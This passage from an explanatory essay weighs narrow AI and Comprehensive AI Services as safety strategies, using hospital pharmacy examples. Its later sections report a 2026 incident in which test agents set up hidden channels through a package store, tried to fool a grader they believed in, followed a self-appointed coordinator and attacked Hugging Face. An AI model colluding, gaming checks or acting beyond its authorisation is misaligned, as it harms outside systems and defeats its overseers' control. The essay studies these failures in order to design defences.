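His example of the level of power he has in mind is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and that the example slightly overestimates the power needed.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested an exception in a written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021. He thought a system that understood mathematics, and perhaps some other sciences, better than people do but had no goals in the outside world might help researchers solve alignment before anyone built one that would try to take over. Yudkowsky agreed that if proving theorems could save the world, building a theorem-prover would be the obvious thing to work on. He even thought a system might prove one very hard theorem using a huge number of shallow patterns. But he saw little overlap between proving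 theorems and solving alignment, which he expected to involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail.

They also disagreed about how closely such skills are connected. Ngo argued that evolution had shaped people to compete for power but hardly at all to do science, so a machine trained on science could become good at it without also becoming good at competing for power. Yudkowsky thought the skills have more in common than people realize, for the same reasons that narrow abilities are hard to train alone. He was less worried about a mathematical system with the general intelligence of a dull person than about one with the general intelligence of Einstein.

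In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argued that no single act has to save everyone. He thought safe systems of moderate ability could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that a dangerous system would otherwise use to grow very quickly. He expected AI to become useful for research well before it became catastrophic, because reviewing an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it.

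He also thought Yudkowsky's plan was less realistic than ordinary politics. A company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could impose whatever else it liked, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence and respond strongly.

Christiano's reply works only if systems that are safe because they are limited can still contribute to alignment research soon enough. MAI-DxO is weak evidence for this, since it is very useful at a hard intellectual task while taking no action beyond asking questions and requesting tests. But it uses a broad model, and nobody has shown that a model with deliberately narrow abilities could be similarly useful for alignment research.

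The objection also doesn't apply to every use of narrow AI. The hypothetical hospital needs its program to keep the shelves full, not to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky could accept that the program is safe and still say that a world full of such programs is in danger. He is arguing against narrow AI as a complete answer to the problem, which would have to include some way to restrain other developers.

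### Limits on everyone

An agreement that binds all developers could restrain them and also reduce the competitive disadvantage of building narrow systems. Suppose two companies can each build either a narrow system or a general one. Each earns 10 if they make the same choice. If only one builds a general system, it takes customers from the other and earns 14, while the other earns 6. Each general system also creates a risk that costs each company 3. The table shows the first company's earnings after subtracting the cost of these risks.

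| First company's choice | Rival builds a narrow system | Rival builds a general system |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | 10 | 3 |
| General system | 11 | 4 |

Whatever its rival does, the first company earns 1 more by building the general system than by building the narrow one. The rival is in the same position, so both build general systems and each ends up with 4, although each could have had 10 if both had built narrow ones. A fine greater than 1 for building a general system reverses the incentive. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the fine has to be greater than 4.

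Aguirre's proposal for strict liability would change the incentive in a similar way. Karnofsky also expected that a race for power would require this kind of measure. He reasoned that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent wouldn't use anyone's theory of safe goals, so the remedy had to be security that prevents such releases.

Yudkowsky doubts that agreements can last. MIRI's list of difficulties includes the claim that restraint by the leading developers only postpones the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. Otherwise the number of groups that could build a dangerous system keeps growing, and an agreement has to cover newcomers who never signed it. Christiano agrees that this would be difficult, because countries have often failed at this kind of cooperation even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. He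 still thinks an agreement has a better chance than a company taking control.

Even a temporary delay can be worthwhile. It gives researchers more time to learn how to build capable systems safely, and Yudkowsky himself has since argued that humanity should back off and find ways to increase human intelligence before going further. How much a delay helps depends on how people use it and on whether progress in hardware and software meanwhile makes the next dangerous system easier to build.

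Any agreement would also need a way to check what companies have built. If the agreement limited systems' abilities, inspectors couldn't rely on a product's description or its ordinary output. The pharmacy's forecasting program and a general-purpose model could produce identical order sheets, so inspectors would have to examine the model itself, or the data and computing used to train it.

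## Combining narrow systems to do broad work

Companies would have less reason to break an agreement on narrow systems if many such systems together could do whatever a general one can. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that they could, and he called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a system that delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time, so it resembles what Yudkowsky called a task.

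Drexler argues that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, including building new services. A collection of services that can build whatever service it lacks could do nearly anything, and no part of it would need a general goal. Drexler (2019) summarized the claim as "Automated service development is general intelligence" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from that January.

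He also wanted to separate building a service from using it. A translation program doesn't need the machinery for building AI systems, and its developers can test a finished version before anyone relies on it. A machine that keeps rewriting itself is much harder to test, because the tested version may not be the one that runs the next day.

Drexler's services do narrow jobs but may have very broad knowledge. Translation, his example of a safe service, would improve with knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. He expected that training the system for both quality and efficiency would make it use that knowledge only to translate. CAIS therefore limits a system's goal but not its abilities, so general-purpose models could serve as its parts. The invented pharmacy's forecasting program is narrower than CAIS requires, because its knowledge is limited to stock.

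### Following one request

Suppose the hospital connects its forecasting program to a purchasing service and a staffing service, and adds a coordinating service to communicate with people. A manager types a message to it saying that a 20-bed ward will open on 1 March and needs its medicines ready.

| Step | Who does it | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Coordinating service | A question: is the ward surgical or medical? | The manager answers |
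| Estimate demand | Forecasting program | Packs of each medicine per week | Comparison with similar wards |
| Plan the orders | Purchasing service | Quantities, prices and delivery dates | Budget, approved suppliers and stock cap |
| Plan the work | Staffing service | Shifts for unpacking and shelving | Limits on working hours |
| Put the plan together | Coordinating service | One plan with dates and a total cost | A pharmacist approves it |

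The last step can uncover conflicts that no single service would detect. If the cheapest supplier delivers on a Sunday, when nobody works, the coordinating service has to send one part back for another try. The new delivery date may then push the price over budget. A limit of three rounds, after which a person decides, keeps the revisions from going on indefinitely.

Drexler suggested assigning work among thousands of services by representing tasks and services as points in a space where similar things lie close together. In a toy version, three numbers describe how much a job involves quantities, work schedules and free text. The forecasting program is at (1, 0, 0) and the staffing service is at (0.3, 1, 0.1). Estimating the new ward's demand is at (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), which is 0.24 from the forecasting program and 1.09 from the staffing service, so the forecasting program gets the job. Writing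 a letter to a supplier is at (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), more than 1.2 from both. If services only take jobs within a distance of 0.5, neither gets the letter, and the request goes to a service that builds new services.

Being close in this space doesn't make a job acceptable. "Buy insulin for the ward" and "buy all the insulin in the region" would lie near each other, and the purchasing service could carry out either, so something other than closeness has to limit what it may buy.

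Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of the five steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole plan is right 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time. A checker that catches 90% of the faulty plans would cut the error rate from 4.9% to 0.5%. But if half the faults come from a misinterpretation that the checker also makes, perhaps because it runs on the same model, it misses all of those. If it still catches 90% of the rest, the error rate falls only to 2.7%.

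### Whether one trained system would do better

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) remained sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions after several conversations with him. Ngo agreed that services would surpass people in many areas before any single system surpassed them in all areas. But he thought Drexler underestimated how much the services would come to resemble a single agent with a goal. He added that CAIS might describe the first stage of AI development well but be a poor guide to the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

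One reason to expect convergence is that assembled systems lose information when one part passes its output to the next. The forecasting program might pass on "12 packs" without the information that this is a guess from three past uses. The purchasing service would then treat it like any other figure. A single system trained on the resulting shortages and waste could learn to use the uncertainty. The hospital could add a column for uncertainty, but its staff can only fix the information losses they know about.

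In his report, Drexler accepted that training one system from raw input to final result is powerful, and he counted such a system as a service if its job is limited in scope. For broad ability, he thought it best to combine focused skills. He pointed out that organisations, which divide knowledge and labour among specialists, already do things no individual can, and that networks trained on seemingly indivisible tasks learn to divide the labour internally.

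Contrary to what Drexler expected, developers now get most broad ability from general-purpose models. In Microsoft's diagnostic test, a single such model working alone achieved most of the accuracy it reached when organised into a panel. Four years after the report, Drexler wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well. He seems partly right, because a company can use one model as a translator in one request and a scheduler in the next, and each request can have an end.

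However, this way of saving the model gives up a safety advantage. Separate programs that each lack most skills can't do much outside their jobs. A general-purpose system briefly assigned to scheduling still has its other skills, so its safety depends on whether it sticks to scheduling.

### The service that plans

Someone or something has to decide how to divide a large job. Drexler said that some services would coordinate others. A coordinator for the whole hospital would need to understand medicines, prices, staff, buildings and the law. If it also chose plans by how well they would serve the hospital in the long run, it would be a general agent, and the specialised services would be its tools.

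He replied that planning can be split up too. In engineering design, for example, one system can propose designs, others can estimate their costs or look for faults, and people can choose. None of the systems has to pursue the finished product as its own goal. Several systems can also compete to propose designs, with others rewarded for finding flaws in them. At the hospital, the coordinating service could give a manager three staffing plans with their costs and let the manager choose, much as Christiano imagined people making long-term plans with capable assistants.

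Drexler saw little competitive pressure to remove the manager. Tactical decisions, such as steering a car, require speed, but he thought quality mattered more in strategy, and a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest an excellent option. He also expected senior people to want to keep their authority. He conceded that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing" advice, in which case the manager still chooses but the system has shaped the choice.

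Critics doubted that owners would be content with suggestions. One pointed out that an agent told to earn money, with little or no supervision, would be extremely valuable to its owner. A set of services might do everything the productive economy needs without providing such an agent. Another critic worried about military systems, where goals are hard to specify and falling behind a rival looks dangerous. The same pressures came up in the debate over tool AI, but here they apply to the coordinator rather than the whole system.

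People may also have little time to choose. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019), a summary of Drexler's report of the same name, describes how automated research could carry AI past human ability before any single general agent appears. Drexler thought people could guide and monitor such research without being inside its fastest loop. But if AI services built a hundred new services a day, people couldn't examine each one in detail, so they would rely on automatic tests to decide which ones may run.

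Drexler called his framework mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. If its prediction is correct, developers will build services anyway because that is the practical way to work. But some developers may ignore its advice and use the services to build general agents. Drexler listed among the risks that advanced services could make it easier to build a dangerous general agent and could give bad actors more power. He wrote that CAIS would mitigate the problem of controlling such agents but not solve it.

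### When every part passes its test

Services can also cause harm together when none of them is an agent and nobody misuses them. Suppose the wards use 100 packs of a medicine every week. When the hospital joins its services, a technician connects the forecasting program to the purchasing records instead of the wards' records. It now predicts that next week's demand will equal last week's order. The purchasing service orders the forecast plus a 10% margin. After *n* weeks, the weekly order is

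100 × 1.1ⁿ

The tenth order is for 259 packs, although the wards still use only 100 a week. By then the surplus is about 750 packs, more than seven weeks' real use. A cap of six weeks' usual use should have prevented this, but if the software calculates usual use from the latest order, the cap has grown to 1,556 packs.

Each part would look fine by itself. The forecasts are within 10% of the next order, the purchasing service follows its rule exactly, and no order exceeds the cap. The fault is in the loop that connects them, and a tester could find it only by comparing the orders with what the wards used.

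Drexler recognised this kind of problem. He argued that a group of systems has a different structure from a single agent and needn't maximise any one thing, even if each member does. But he wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the group "call for further study". One critic thought his report still put too much weight on what people would choose to do with the services and too little on how to design a safe overall system of people and machines. Each developer could then say that they were only building a service and that someone else was responsible for the combined result.

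### Separate tasks and a joint attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each assigned to use one particular flaw in one program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all had access to an internal store of software packages and found that they could leave messages there.

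METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

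The agents came to share a goal that no one had given them, because many of them faced the same obstacle. They had quickly found a way to work out the hidden data without using the intended flaw, but believed that a grader would read their records and fail them for it. Hundreds of agents with different assignments worked on fooling the grader, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using that check, so the agents gained nothing by trying to get round it.

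One agent also became a coordinator without anyone appointing it. It had the same assignment as the agent that started the message board but more computing left to use, and it sent out hundreds of jobs. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own assignments to run experiments for the group. A planner with a broad aim had arisen among systems with narrow aims, which is close to what critics of CAIS had feared.

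Agents also accepted one another's authority. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it.

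METR's figures are somewhat uncertain. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents used one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators found errors in their analysis. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report said so. OpenAI's account agrees on the main events.

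### Small assignments and general abilities

The incident is strong evidence that giving each agent a small, separate task doesn't confine a group of agents. It is much weaker evidence about systems that lack general abilities. The agents in the incident could write software, read one another's messages, plan for days and talk others into taking risks. The invented pharmacy's forecasting program couldn't read their message board or adopt another system's goal, though it could still take part in a harmful feedback loop.

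It is a better test of CAIS built from general-purpose models, though still not a typical one. Several conditions made cooperation easier:

- About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same internal research model, which may be why agents often understood one another's terse messages immediately.
- OpenAI trains models to work together using an approved tool, and believes that this training led some to look for other ways to communicate.
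- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198, or 22%, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.
- OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses with customers. In later tests, its usual instructions and surrounding software cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure by a factor of up to more than 100.

Drexler's report had claimed that people could readily prevent collusion among very capable oracles, because collusion is fragile. The incident shows that collusion can start with one note and resume after earlier messages are erased. OpenAI had rebuilt the package store only days earlier, after agents used it in the same way, and the rebuilding had erased their messages. This doesn't refute Drexler's claim, since oracles only answer questions and these agents could run code.

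Different models with no common store would probably have cooperated less well. Nobody has repeated the test that way, so the size of the difference is unknown. Groups that mix narrow programs with one or two general-purpose models are also untested. Many organisations may end up using this mix, since they already have the narrow programs and would add a general-purpose model to coordinate them.

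### Checking the whole

A designer can begin by listing every way one service can affect another. Four services have 4 × 3 = 12 possible one-way links. If the pharmacy's three specialised services communicate only through the coordinating service, the system needs six of those links. The designer should block the other six and then test the blocks by trying to get around them, including through anything the services share, such as a folder, a calendar or a password. OpenAI's diagram of approved links would have shown no connection between its agents, because the package store wasn't meant for communication.

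The services' permissions need checking in combination too. If the staffing service can read employees' home addresses and the purchasing service can email suppliers, the two together can send those addresses out of the hospital, although neither can do it alone. OpenAI similarly warns in its technical report on the incident that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that nobody sees when assessing each weakness separately. It recommends several independent controls for each security aim, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

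Messages between services should carry information but no authority. If the forecasting program reports a shortage, the purchasing service can use the figure, but a message telling it to ignore the budget should have no effect, whoever sent it. Proving the sender's identity doesn't give the message authority. Some of OpenAI's agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, which made other agents trust their orders more but gave them no right to issue those orders. Only a named person should be able to expand what a service is allowed to do, through a channel that the services can't write to.

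The hospital also needs measurements from outside the loop. Comparing total orders with what the wards dispensed would expose the runaway purchases in the second or third week. One person should receive these figures along with every service's alerts, because each warning about a group tends to show only part of the problem. An internal team at OpenAI saw message-board activity in late May, and on 27 June staff linked an alert to agents using the package store for messages. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp the significance. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

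Before the services go live, testers should run them together on a request that can't succeed, such as stocking a medicine that no supplier makes. The right result is a short report to the pharmacist. If the purchasing service keeps searching, or the coordinating service keeps sending the others retry requests, the combined system lacks a stopping point even if each service has one. Testers should repeat this test whenever someone adds or updates a service, since the change can create a loop among the services.

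They should also practise switching everything off halfway through. The hospital needs to keep a list of unfinished actions outside the services, so that a pharmacist can see which orders and shifts she still has to cancel.
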